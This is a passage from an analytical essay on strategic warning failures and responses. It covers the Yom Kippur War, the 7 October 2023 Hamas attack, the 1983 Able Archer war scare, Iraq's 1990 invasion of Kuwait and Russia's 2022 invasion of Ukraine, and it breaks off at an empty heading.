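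Each of these points also has an innocent explanation. Marwan had no radio and had to arrange a meeting abroad, so the Mossad never expected him to give a last-minute warning. The May attack was a real plan that Sadat postponed, and Marwan reported the postponement too. He may not have known what time the October attack would start, because Egypt's war minister was settling arrangements in Damascus on the day Marwan was in Libya.

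The information Marwan gave Israel is the best evidence against Zeira's theory that he was a double agent. He reported Sadat's decision to fight without new aircraft, which contradicted the conception a year before the war. He also supplied the plan for crossing the canal, which Bar-Joseph says the Egyptians followed almost unchanged. A deceiver could have kept quiet on 5 October, when Zeira was still telling everyone that war was unlikely, but Marwan gave the warning that made Israel mobilise and suggested a way to stop the attack. Egypt's later leaders honoured him as a patriot, but they had reason to do so whether or not he had betrayed them. He died in a fall from his London balcony in 2007, and the coroner could not establish why he fell. He was more likely a genuine spy whose information Israel used badly.

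### "Jericho Wall", 2018 to 2023

Israeli intelligence had Hamas's plan for the October 2023 attack years before it was carried out. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, named after the Israeli code name for the plan, reports that the services obtained a first, general version in 2018 and brought it to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's attention. A more detailed version followed in May 2022. The plan was to break through the border fence, overrun the army's Gaza Division and attack Israeli communities and bases.

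Most senior officers thought the attack plan described a force Hamas hoped to build one day. The army's Operations Directorate discussed the plan twice in 2022 and took no new measures. That November, Southern Command devoted one page of a 60-page document to a large attack above ground, which it called a "raid". Its most extreme scenario had several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. According to army findings reported by JNS, a news agency, about 5,500 people crossed through 114 breaches on 7 October.

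Some of the officers who studied the 2022 version did not know about the earlier one, so they could not see that Hamas had been developing the plan for years. General Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, says he first heard of the plan after the war had begun, although he had headed both Military Intelligence and Southern Command. Investigators later found that Hamas had come close to carrying out the plan at least twice in the preceding two years, and Israeli intelligence had not noticed either time.

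Two or three non-commissioned officers insisted that Hamas could carry out its attack plan. One of them, known as "V", emailed the Gaza Division's intelligence director and others shortly before the attack. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, quotes her argument that Hamas had rehearsed the plan and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". The division's intelligence officer firmly rejected the scenario, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. Lookouts on the border also reported more training and convoys of armed men near the fence.

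Israel's leaders did receive some strategic warning. In July 2023 Ronen Bar, head of the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, told Netanyahu that he was giving him a strategic warning of war. Bar-Joseph adds that Military Intelligence sent the prime minister four letters that year, warning that Israel's internal conflict over judicial reform made the country look weak to its enemies. None of this changed the assessment that Israel had deterred Hamas from a large war.

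### The night of 6–7 October

The Shin Bet had arranged for Israeli SIM cards to reach Hamas fighters, who were likely to switch them on before a ground attack. A former head of Military Intelligence compared them to a flashing red button that "screams war." Hamas activated 45 of them between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack. According to a summary of the Shin Bet's inquiry reported by Michigan Public (2025), officers discounted the signal because Hamas had activated a similar number a year earlier and nothing had followed.

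The SIM cards were one of five warning signs that night, according to army investigators in Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. Another was movement among Hamas's rocket units. Officers attributed the activity to Hamas's nervousness about leaks from an Israeli cabinet meeting, which had suggested that Israel might assassinate the group's leaders.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far an officer can underestimate the chance of an attack by explaining away the signs one at a time. Suppose the officer starts with a 1 per cent chance of an attack, and each sign is three times as likely before an attack as on an ordinary night. One sign raises the chance to about 3 per cent, and five independent signs raise it to about 71 per cent, because each triples the odds. If the officer explains away each sign before considering the next, the estimate never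 rises above 3 per cent. The real signs were not independent, since a nervous Hamas could have produced several of them, and the officers also had reassuring reports. The right figure was therefore lower than 71 per cent, but even a much lower figure would have justified waking the 671 soldiers in the division.

At 03:03 the Shin Bet messaged the other security services and the prime minister's National Security Council that the signs could point to an attack. At 04:30 Bar briefed his deputies and a small team went south. Halevi discussed the situation with the head of Southern Command and the head of operations, but they did not raise the alert level. They planned to increase aerial surveillance the next day. The air force commander did not know about their discussions, and the head of Military Intelligence knew but did not take part. The offices of Netanyahu and the defence minister received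 reports during the night, but their military secretaries did not wake them. Hamas attacked at 06:29, nearly three and a half hours after the Shin Bet's message.

Protecting sources was one reason for keeping the troops uninformed. If Hamas had seen them preparing, it might have realised that Israel was monitoring its phones. The investigators concluded that commanders could have improved readiness without revealing the monitoring, and that an alert would have been likely if any one authority had had all the information.

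### What Israel had learned since 1973

The Agranat Commission wanted the government to hear more than one assessment, and called for a habit of critical thinking inside Military Intelligence. By 2023 the Shin Bet had its own analysts, but their assessment added little because the service shared the army's belief that Hamas wanted quiet. Bar-Joseph adds that the two services had never clearly settled which was responsible for warning of a large attack from Gaza. The army also set up "red teams" to challenge accepted views, but at the end of September 2023 they reported that Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas in Gaza, was acting pragmatically and did not want to escalate.

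Intelligence collection had changed more than analysis. In 1973 Israel had well-placed spies in Egypt, and its leaders saw Marwan's reports in raw form, so his last warning could reach Meir without Zeira's approval. By 2023 the services had few good human sources in Gaza. They relied on expensive electronic surveillance of Hamas's leaders, while Unit 8200, the army's eavesdropping unit, had stopped listening to the simple radios that fighters used in training. Israel National News reports that a committee under General Sami Turgeman, which reviewed the army's inquiries, nevertheless found that the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence. Bar-Joseph disagrees and argues that collection failed in 2023 as well as analysis. The committee is persuasive about the years before the attack, when Israel had the plan for it, but Bar-Joseph's argument is stronger for the last two days, when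 an agent among the thousands of fighters might have revealed the date.

The army judged its surprise and collapse in 2023 to be worse than in 1973, according to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. The October Council, a campaign group, reports that some soldiers and officers are still afraid to raise warnings (Gordon and Rubinstein, *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns*, 2026). Israel has also been slower to investigate than it was after the 1973 war. The government of 1973 set up the Agranat Commission 46 days after the war began and had its first report within six months. More than three years after the Hamas attack, there is still no state commission. In November 2026, parliament voted 65 to 50 to give first approval to a bill that would create one (The Straits Times, *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry*,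 2026). The bill needs further votes, and the commission would then have a year to produce an interim report.

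## The Able Archer war scare, 1983: a danger recognised years later

In November 1983, while NATO, the Western military alliance, rehearsed a nuclear war, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland prepared nuclear weapons for use. American analysts told President Ronald Reagan in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not really expect an attack. This may have been the reverse of Israel's mistake in 1973, when its analysts took Egypt's preparations for an attack as a sign of fear. By 1988 some American analysts had changed their minds, but historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were.

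### The exercise and Operation RYAN

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The historian Simon Miles describes the 1983 script in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. Soviet troops invade West Germany on 4 November and use chemical weapons, and NATO replies with nuclear strikes on East European cities. When these fail to stop the advance, NATO launches an all-out attack. Staff officers acted this out from 7 to 11 November. Some accounts give 2 November as the start of the exercise, but Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) disputes this, citing a US Air Force report written at the time.

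Some features of the 1983 exercise could have looked like real preparations for war. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, reports that NATO's messages moved its forces on paper from normal readiness to general alert, whereas in earlier years they had been at general alert throughout. It also reports that some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, add that the wider autumn manoeuvres had included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe.

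The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, was already looking for such signs. In May 1981 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, told officers at a closed conference to keep a permanent watch for American war preparations. The effort was called Operation RYAN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. According to the CIA, the KGB cabled its stations abroad on 17 February 1983 that the task was "now of particularly grave importance".

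Moscow assumed that NATO would need seven to ten days between a preliminary decision and a strike. Its officers had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. Their list of warning signs included unusual activity at military bases, but also blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. The London station once reported a local campaign for blood donors, and in March 1984 Moscow praised the report as especially interesting. Most officers in London doubted that an attack was coming but still reported whatever matched the list, which gave Moscow more reason to worry.

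The Soviets also had reasons for their fear. Senior Soviet commanders remembered Germany's surprise attack in 1941. The United States was about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and the Soviets calculated, probably wrongly, that these could reach Moscow with about eight minutes' warning. Andropov, the Soviet leader since November 1982, was seriously ill, and the board thought he was probably the only person who could order the use of nuclear weapons at a moment's notice.

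### The Soviet alert and General Perroots

Unusual Soviet military activity began on 20 October. From 4 to 10 November Soviet air units stopped all flights except reconnaissance, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some forces went to 30 minutes' readiness around the clock. About a third of Soviet air force units took similar measures. Censors removed many details from the board's report, but records released later supplied some of them. Jones and Hoffman reported in *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets* (2021) that fighter-bombers in East Germany had been on 24-hour alert, loaded with nuclear bombs.

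General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, learned of the East German alert on the morning of 5 November, about two and a half days after it began. His commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether to raise the readiness of American aircraft. Perroots advised him to wait because the evidence did not justify higher readiness. Perroots did not yet know about the alert in Poland. A report on that alert, dated 2 December, described preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons, but the exercise had ended three weeks earlier.

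Perroots set this out in a memorandum of January 1989, which became public in 2021 (National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare “Potentially Disastrous”* (2021)). He wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known everything at the time. Slow intelligence may have done some good here. Together, the two reports looked like preparation for a Soviet attack, and Perroots had no guidance that the Soviets might be preparing because they were afraid. If Minter had put real aircraft on alert during a simulated alert, the KGB might have taken it for the sign it was looking for.

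### Four years to revise an assessment

| Date | Event | Time since the exercise ended |
|---|---|---|
| March 1984 | Britain raises the Soviet fear of attack with the Americans | 4 months |
| May 1984 | A US estimate finds that the fear is not genuine | 6 months |
| June 1984 | Reagan reads a memorandum that takes it more seriously | 7 months |
| August 1984 | A second estimate repeats the first | 9 months |
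| October 1985 | US agencies receive Oleg Gordievsky's full account | 23 months |
| February 1988 | A US estimate accepts that some leaders were afraid | 4 years 3 months |
| February 1990 | The president's board criticises the 1984 estimates | 6 years 3 months |
| October 2015 | The board's report becomes public | Almost 32 years |

Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, told his handlers about RYAN and Moscow's growing anxiety. Britain's ambassador took the matter to Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official, but the department's intelligence bureau had prepared a sceptical briefing. The officer responsible for it later said he had meant to "discourage the British". Some Americans suspected the Foreign Office of using the story to make Reagan soften his language and delay the new missiles. Some officials in Britain's defence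 ministry were sceptical too.

The US agencies wrote in their May 1984 estimate that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation". They reasoned that leaders who expected an attack would have alerted all their forces, not just selected air units, and they found a separate explanation for each unusual activity. They were too confident, given that they admitted they knew little about how the Kremlin made decisions and had not been able to study how the Soviets might have interpreted recent NATO exercises. The State Department later asked for a version of the estimate to show NATO allies. Jones and colleagues found that this version left out Able Archer, although the allies had taken part in it.

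In June William Casey, the CIA's director, sent Reagan his warning staff's view, which differed from the agencies' judgement. The staff listed Soviet measures that imposed real burdens, such as longer military service and keeping army trucks back from the harvest. Casey argued that a government would not accept such burdens only for propaganda. Reagan called the events "really scary", according to Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser. The agencies kept to their judgement in August.

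Reagan had considered the possibility long before then. On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the Americans ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. He adopted a friendlier policy towards them from January 1984, but McFarlane said in 1988 that Reagan had long planned that change and that Gordievsky's reports had not caused it.

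Gordievsky defected in July 1985, and a fuller version of his account reached a small circle in Washington that October. The agencies accepted much of it in 1988, but in an annex that few people could read. Analysts were still doubtful in a more widely read estimate that December, so 1988 is, if anything, too early a date for recognition. Perroots sent his memorandum to the board just before he retired, and the board spent the next year on its review. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, requested the review in 2004 and obtained it eleven years later.

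### Why fear is harder to detect than weapons

The board listed three explanations that would have fitted much of the evidence in 1984: the Soviets were trying to frighten Western voters into rejecting the new missiles, rival factions in the Kremlin were exaggerating the danger for their own purposes, or Soviet leaders believed an attack might come. Analysts could not use Soviet speeches about the danger of war to tell these explanations apart, because a propagandist and a frightened leader would say much the same thing. The costly measures Casey pointed to were better evidence. They made pure propaganda less likely, but a government might also take such measures because it worried about the balance of power in ten years' time.

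Frightened leaders may also hide what they are doing to avoid provoking the attack they fear. The Soviets gave many of their orders in secret. The halt in flying was hard to notice because few aircraft would have flown during the 7 November holiday anyway. American analysts also assumed units they had no information about had not raised their readiness, which made the alert look smaller than it may have been.

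The Americans also knew that they were not planning an attack. McFarlane found it hard to believe that anyone could fear one, because he knew the idea was preposterous. To see the danger as Moscow saw it, analysts would have had to compare American military activity with the Soviet reactions to it, but many officials could not do this because the American operations were secret. The American warning system was also designed to detect a Soviet attack, and it had no good way to detect that the Soviets were expecting an American one.

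### How close the two sides came to war

Nate Jones, who led the effort to declassify the board's review, believes the danger was real. The review is his strongest evidence, because the board read hundreds of documents, many of them still secret, and held more than 75 interviews. The board had "little doubt" that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviets, though it found the depth of their concern hard to judge. The National Security Archive (2018) has published Soviet records, including a speech by Andropov about the risk of war. It argues that some members of the Soviet leadership, army and intelligence services feared a first strike under cover of the autumn exercises. An earlier history, the CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), also concluded that the war scare was real.

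Miles replies that nearly all the evidence linking RYAN to Able Archer comes from Gordievsky's memory. Gordievsky recalled a telegram of 8 or 9 November reporting an alert at American bases, but nobody has found it in the archives. Miles also describes RYAN as an unfinished research project to analyse intelligence by computer, whose list of indicators the KGB did not settle until 1986. This is a good reason to doubt that a computer nearly started a war, but it is less convincing about the officers abroad, who had been under orders to look for signs since at least February 1983.

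Miles's best evidence is that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, dealt mainly with domestic business at its first two meetings after Able Archer. In September it had held an emergency meeting after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Former generals and diplomats told interviewers that they had not expected an attack, and several had never heard of the exercise. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance, and their best spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. A month after Perroots's memorandum was released, Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, still rejected the idea of a near miss.

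Accounts also disagree about what the alert was for. Miles thinks the Soviets were mainly showing Washington that they were ready, as both sides often did during large exercises. But a secret order is an odd way to send a signal. He adds that the Soviets ended the alert on 9 November, just as the exercise's script turned to nuclear weapons and an attack would have been easiest to disguise. By the board's account, the halt in flying lasted until 10 November, which weakens this argument.

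Soviet leaders probably did not expect an attack that week, since their meetings and memoirs show little trace of such a fear. The week was still dangerous, because aircraft with nuclear bombs were waiting on short notice and their commanders did not know for certain what NATO would do next. An accident or an American counter-alert could have made things much worse, but nobody has enough evidence to say how likely that was.

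### What a correct assessment would have allowed

If the Americans had understood Soviet fears by 20 October, they would have had 18 days before the main part of the exercise. They could have left out the dummy warheads or moved the date away from the Soviet holiday, as Perroots later suggested. The White House may have kept Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise anyway, to make clear that it was only a rehearsal. Miles reports this from a 1989 interview with McFarlane, but McFarlane told the board at about the same time that he could not remember hearing of the exercise.

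Reagan could also have sent Andropov a private reassurance, though it might not have worked. Andropov was very ill, and a few months later the Kremlin refused to receive Reagan's envoy to Andropov's successor.

The board wanted analysts to give leaders the probability of each explanation and the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. The analysts could do this without being sure that the fear was real. The threshold from the Syrian case, *C*/(*B* + *C*), applies here too if *p* is the probability that the Soviets were afraid, *B* is the harm that reassurance would prevent if they were, and *C* is the harm it would do if they were not. If *B* is 50 times *C*, reassurance is worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 2 per cent, so an analyst who was 90 per cent sure that the Soviets were bluffing should still have recommended it.

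That calculation holds only when *C* is small. Postponing the Pershing missile deployment would have given Moscow what a propaganda campaign was meant to achieve, so *C* would have been much larger. The measure with the smallest *C* was to tell commanders in Europe that the Soviets might raise their readiness out of fear. With that warning, Perroots would have had a reason to advise against a counter-alert even if the report from Poland had arrived in time.

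## Invasions seen coming: Kuwait in 1990 and Ukraine in 2022

An army gathering at a border is easier to observe than Soviet fear was in 1983, because satellites can photograph it. The United States watched Iraqi troops assemble near Kuwait for about two weeks before Iraq invaded on 2 August 1990, and it followed Russia's preparations around Ukraine for months before Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. Some American officials correctly predicted each invasion, but governments did more in the first week or so after each attack than in all the weeks or months before it.

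### Sixteen days at the Kuwaiti border

Iraq came out of its war with Iran in 1988 deep in debt. Its ruler, Saddam Hussein, accused Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates of driving down the price of oil by pumping more than they had agreed to. On 17 July 1990 he threatened "effective action" in a speech, and US agencies received their first unconfirmed reports of troops massing in southern Iraq. Bruce Riedel, then at the CIA, recalls in the Brookings Institution's *The Kuwait Crisis 25 Years Later* (2015) that within 48 hours the agency had detected Iraq's best troops, the Republican Guard, moving to the border. By 25 July Iraq had mobilised more than 100,000 men, according to Al-Monitor (2015).

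*A Chronology of Defense Intelligence in the Gulf War* (Shellum 1997, republished by the Federation of American Scientists) records day by day what the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) saw and wrote. It shows that DIA officers disagreed for most of the crisis.

| Date | Evidence | DIA judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Two divisions are moving towards the border | The Middle East officer says this is "not a rehearsal" |
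| 20 July | Tanks and artillery are 30 miles from Kuwait | Analysts write that Iraq is unlikely to use significant force |
| 22 July | More than 3,000 vehicles are heading south | DIA sets up a working group |
| 25 July | Iraq has enough troops to take all of Kuwait in five days | Analysts still think an attack unlikely |
| 27 July | Supply units are moving south | Analysts report that tension is easing, but the Middle East officer tells Kuwait's ambassador that Iraq will invade |
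| 1 August | Artillery is in forward positions | DIA warns that an invasion is imminent |

Pat Lang, the Middle East officer, wrote on 30 July that the Iraqi force was too large for a bluff, so Saddam "intends to use it". General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took this as Lang's personal opinion, according to *The Commanders*, Bob Woodward's account of Pentagon decisions. Powell pointed out that the Iraqis still lacked the communications, munitions and air support for an attack. His caution was reasonable, but an army can put these in place in a day or two. On 1 August Lang sent an urgent message forecasting an attack that night or the next morning.

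Charles Allen, the CIA's national intelligence officer for warning, had reached a similar view a week earlier. On 25 July he issued a memorandum he called a "warning of war". SourceWatch's *Charles E. Allen* quotes the scholar Richard Russell's summary of it. Allen wrote that Iraq could soon occupy much of Kuwait, and he put the chance of some kind of military operation above 60 per cent. On 1 August he issued a "warning of attack". In 1973 he had wrongly told President Nixon that Egypt and Syria were bluffing.

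Allen's 60 per cent estimate covered anything from a border raid upwards, so even readers who took his warning seriously could expect something small. Analysts writing in the CIA's *National Intelligence Daily for Wednesday, 25 July 1990* (1990) thought that Iraq "probably is not bluffing", but they expected a limited operation to put pressure on Kuwait. Allen disagreed about the scale. He told Mitzel (1997), in *When Will We Listen?*, that Iraq had gathered many more troops than it needed to seize Kuwait's share of a disputed oil field. In the CIA's *National Intelligence Daily for Monday, 30 July 1990* (1990), analysts still explained Saddam's behaviour as extortion that he would probably repeat.

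The first sign came on 17 July. The best date for recognition is 1 August, when DIA and Central Command, the American military headquarters for the Middle East, both declared their highest level of alert. No US command or agency had ever done so before a conflict began. The alerts gave Washington less than a day of tactical warning.

Mitzel, an air force officer, argues that Saddam's public speeches alone should have made the invasion look nearly certain by 17 July. The speeches deserved more attention, since Saddam had described Kuwait's oil policy as a kind of war. But they could also have been part of a campaign to extort money, and his other violent speeches that year, including a threat to burn half of Israel, had not led to war.

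### Glaspie's meeting and the Arab assurances

Saddam summoned the American ambassador, April Glaspie, on 25 July. According to a transcript Iraq later released, she told him that Washington had no opinion on "Arab-Arab conflicts, like your border disagreement with Kuwait". Saddam said he would do nothing before talks with the Kuwaitis, but he warned her not to push Iraq into war. In her cable to Washington, she called his wish for a peaceful settlement "surely sincere".

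Glaspie was repeating what her government was saying in public, though critics later accused her of giving Saddam permission to invade. MERIP's *Washington Watch* (1991) reports that the State Department's spokeswoman told journalists on 24 July that the United States had no defence treaty with Kuwait, and that John Kelly, the official in charge of Middle East policy, told Congress much the same two days before the invasion. Iraqi divisions had already been moving for almost a week when Glaspie met Saddam, so she did not set them in motion.

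She and her superiors may still have missed a chance to stop them. CIA analysts thought at the time that Saddam was almost certainly afraid that anything more than a limited incursion would bring in the United States. James Baker, the secretary of state, later agreed that stronger words could have prevented the invasion, according to The National Interest's *When Deterrence Failed*. Nobody knows whether Saddam would have believed a stronger warning.

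Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, and the kings of Saudi Arabia and Jordan told President George H. W. Bush that Saddam would not do anything so dangerous. Mubarak and King Hussein of Jordan were still reassuring Washington on 31 July. Riedel thinks Bush believed them over his own intelligence agencies because they knew Saddam personally. The CIA had no agent in Iraq who could have contradicted them. Kuwait's rulers also expected a settlement, and on 26 July they partly stood down their army.

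The Arab leaders' confidence came largely from a belief that one Arab state would not invade another. Mitzel counters this belief with the precedent of 1961, when Iraq claimed Kuwait, Britain quickly sent troops there, and Iraq did not invade. Consulting allies usually takes time, but here they answered quickly, and their answers gave Bush a reason to do nothing.

American officials still had some notice. According to an air force chronology in GulfLINK (1996), an archive of Gulf War records, the administration received one warning on 27 or 28 July, and Iraq switched on its air-defence radars on the 29th. The main visible response was to send refuelling aircraft to the Emirates for a joint exercise.

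### Eight days from invasion to arrival

Iraqi troops crossed the border in the early hours of 2 August, still the evening of 1 August in Washington. White House advisers had just suggested that Bush telephone Saddam when they heard of shooting in Kuwait City.

| Washington time | Event | Time since the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August, about 5 a.m. | Bush freezes Iraqi and Kuwaiti assets | 10 hours |
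| About 6 a.m. | The UN Security Council condemns the invasion and demands withdrawal | 11 hours |
| About 8 a.m. | The National Security Council meets | 13 hours |
| 4 August | General Norman Schwarzkopf of Central Command briefs Bush at Camp David | 3 days |
| 6 August | The UN imposes an embargo, and King Fahd agrees to receive US forces | 5 days |
| 7 August | Bush orders the deployment | 6 days |
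| 8–9 August | The first forces arrive in Saudi Arabia | 7–8 days |

The asset freeze came first because Bush could order it under existing law without deploying troops. It kept Kuwait's investments in the United States out of Iraqi hands. This mattered because the Kuwaiti government owned at least $70 billion of assets worldwide, according to a CIA estimate of 25 July.

Bush took longer to decide on military action. Before the first National Security Council meeting he told reporters that he was not discussing intervention. Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser, later wrote that he was appalled by how readily some people at the meeting seemed to accept the loss of Kuwait. The advisers met again on the 3rd and 4th, and on the 5th Bush declared that the aggression would not stand. Riedel remembers Bush asking the CIA's director that day when Iraq would be ready to invade Saudi Arabia,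 and the director answering, "Now, Mr. President".

Kennedy chose a blockade in 1962 before he told his main allies. Bush needed Saudi Arabia's agreement before he could send troops, because they would depend on its airfields and ports. The Institute for Palestine Studies' *Thursday, August 2, 1990* reports that most Arab capitals first asked outside powers to hold back and give Arab diplomacy time. Dick Cheney, the defense secretary, flew to Jeddah with Schwarzkopf and met King Fahd on 6 August. Fahd agreed at once to admit foreign soldiers, whom his country had long tried to keep out. He would hardly have agreed in July, when he thought Saddam was bluffing.

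The first brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division left North Carolina on 8 August and began landing the next day. American fighters were patrolling by then, according to *Desert Shield*, a chapter from a history of the Marines in the war. But *Creating the Shield*, from the US Army's history, reports that after a week the army had just over 4,000 soldiers in Saudi Arabia, with light tanks and a few helicopters, while Iraq had six divisions in Kuwait. Schwarzkopf was still waiting for the 216 heavy tanks of the 24th Infantry Division. The first troops could show Saddam that attacking Saudi Arabia would mean war with the United States, but they probably could not have stopped an attack.

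### An unfinished plan and a timely exercise

For most of the 1980s Central Command had planned for a Soviet invasion of Iran. As the Cold War ended, Schwarzkopf's staff began to prepare for a regional war instead, and in the spring of 1990 they identified Iraq as the most likely aggressor. They tested their new plan for defending the Arabian peninsula, 1002-90, in a computer exercise called Internal Look from 20 to 28 July, while real Iraqi divisions were moving south.

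DIA analysts had written the scenario for the exercise, an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait, in August 1989. That November, the agency judged that Iraq was unlikely to attack Kuwait in the next three years. The Los Angeles Times' *Why the U.S. Didn’t Know* reports that Robert Gates later admitted, as the CIA's director, that the agencies had badly misread Iraq's intentions after its war with Iran. The planners could still prepare for the invasion because they only had to believe that Iraq was capable of it.

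When Iraq invaded, Schwarzkopf already had deployment options to show the president. The exercise had taught his staff that they were short of ships and would have to send combat troops ahead of most supplies. The deployment also drew on older preparations. The 82nd Airborne always kept a brigade ready to start leaving within 18 hours of an alert. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Desert Shield First Lessons Learned* (1990) also credits the ships at Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, that were already loaded with Marine equipment. The first of these ships unloaded within days of the army's arrival.

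The Joint Chiefs had not reviewed the plan, and nobody had matched all its requirements to actual units. Between 10 and 28 August, Central Command and the Pentagon exchanged more than twenty messages changing the deployment order. When the first soldiers arrived, there was almost no supply system. Preparation therefore saved more time on the first decisions and flights than on building up a force that could fight for long.

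### Twenty weeks of warning about Ukraine

Russia had held part of Ukraine since 2014, when it annexed Crimea and backed separatists in the eastern Donbas region. In October 2021 American intelligence and military chiefs told President Joe Biden that Vladimir Putin, Russia's president, was preparing a much larger invasion from several directions. They had satellite photographs, intercepts and reports from human sources. Britain's agencies were reaching the same view. The BBC's *Ukraine* quotes a person directly involved as saying Putin felt he had "a closing window of opportunity". According to those involved, Biden himself decided that the United States should act on the intelligence.

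| Date | Event | Days before the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Early October 2021 | Biden hears of the invasion plan | About 140 |
| 30–31 October | Biden tells the leaders of Britain, France and Germany in Rome | About 116 |
| 2 November | CIA director William Burns is in Moscow | 114 |
| 3 December | US officials reveal a plan involving up to 175,000 troops | 83 |
| 12 January 2022 | Burns meets President Volodymyr Zelensky in Kyiv | 43 |
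| 11 February | Washington urges Americans to leave Ukraine within 48 hours | 13 |
| 18 February | Biden says he is convinced Putin has decided | 6 |
| 22 February | Western governments announce their first new sanctions | 2 |

In Moscow, Burns and the US ambassador, John Sullivan, told Nikolai Patrushev, a hard-line adviser to Putin, that they knew about the plan and that the West would respond severely. Patrushev said nothing about an invasion, according to Massicot (2023), and the two Americans told Biden on their return that Moscow had decided to invade. Burns also spoke to Putin by telephone. Putin went ahead with the invasion even though the warning showed him that he had lost the advantage of surprise.

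Biden's officials then released secret findings at a rate rarely seen before. After the troop estimate in December, they accused Russia in January of sending saboteurs to stage an attack on its own side. Britain said Moscow was considering a Ukrainian politician, whom it named, as a puppet leader. On 3 February the Americans said Russia was planning a fake video of a Ukrainian atrocity. They withheld most of their evidence to protect their sources, and a reporter at the State Department complained that day that an official's statement was not proof.

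The disclosures made it harder for Russia to blame Ukraine for starting the war. They may also have prevented some of the staged attacks, but it is hard to tell whether the publicity stopped them or Russia never intended to carry them out. The officials also could not be sure when Russia would invade. Many news reports, citing Western officials, named 16 February, but the invasion came eight days later.

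### Why Paris, Berlin and Kyiv doubted it

The allies mostly agreed about where the Russian troops were but disagreed about what Putin meant to do with them. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that French intelligence had expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to be monstrous and thought Russia had other options. German officials expected Russia to apply pressure or launch a smaller operation. Bruno Kahl, who ran Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to leave by road.

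Allied officials doubted the American warnings because they remembered the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons in 2003, and because the Americans at first shared their conclusions with little of the underlying evidence. The allies also had good reason to think that Russia had too few troops to occupy a country of some 40 million people. But Putin expected little resistance, and the French were wrong to assume he understood that Russia would lose far more than it could gain by invading.

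Zelensky had further reasons for doubt. Ukraine had lived with Russian troops near its borders since 2014, and Russia had massed forces there in the spring of 2021 without attacking. On 28 January 2022 he complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic. In August he told *The Washington Post* that announcing the danger the previous October would have cost the economy $7 billion a month. He called up reservists only on 22 February, and ordered general mobilisation after the invasion had begun.

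His commanders prepared more than he admitted in public. They saved many aircraft and air defences by dispersing them shortly before the first missiles hit. But they expected the main attack in Donbas and had sent most of their best units east. A study by the Royal United Services Institute, a London research centre, found that the Russians outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by about twelve to one.

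Burns had told Zelensky in January that Russia planned to seize the airport at Hostomel, near Kyiv. Only a few hundred soldiers were guarding it when Russian helicopters landed troops there on the first day of the invasion. Ukrainian artillery and counter-attacks kept the runway out of use, so Russia could not fly in reinforcements as planned. How the Ukrainians fought that day therefore contributed more to the defence of Kyiv than the six weeks of notice did.

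### Sanctions after the invasion

On 26 February, two days after the invasion, the United States, the European Union and their partners agreed to block much of the Russian central bank's foreign reserves and to cut selected Russian banks off from SWIFT, the main international payments messaging network. The measures against the central bank tied up about $300 billion. Germany, which had offered Ukraine 5,000 helmets in January, reversed its policy on weapons the same day and promised 1,000 anti-tank weapons and 500 anti-aircraft missiles.

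Zelensky asked at Munich on 19 February why the West was waiting until bombs were falling to impose sanctions. American officials replied that imposing the full sanctions early would remove their deterrent effect, because Russia would then face no further penalty for invading. The logic is sound, but the threat could deter Putin only if he believed it. Russia had left its central bank reserves within reach of Western governments, which suggests that he did not expect to lose them. A private, specific threat to the central bank might have worked better than general talk of severe consequences, if the allies could have agreed on one in time.

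That argument does not apply to weapons, which would have been more useful before the attack. Britain began flying in about 2,000 anti-tank missiles on 17 January, and the United States let the Baltic states send American ones, but the large deliveries came later. One reason was that American officials wrongly expected Ukraine's regular army to lose quickly, so they thought heavy weapons would be wasted. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours.

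In The Cipher Brief, a former DIA officer blames the slow response on how governments handle warnings. He argues that leaders take the blame personally if they act on a false alarm but share it with many others if they ignore a true one, and that no single office has to turn a warning into action. He contrasts this with the company whose intelligence team he led, which moved its staff in time. But a company can relocate employees without anyone else's consent, while EU sanctions needed 27 governments to agree.

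Although the months of allied talks had delayed action before the invasion on 24 February, they sped up the response afterwards. American and European officials had been drafting sanctions since late 2021, so they had already done most of the design work and had to decide which measures to use. In 1990 there had been no such talks with the Saudis, and Bush had to obtain their consent after Kuwait had fallen.

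### What the first shot changed

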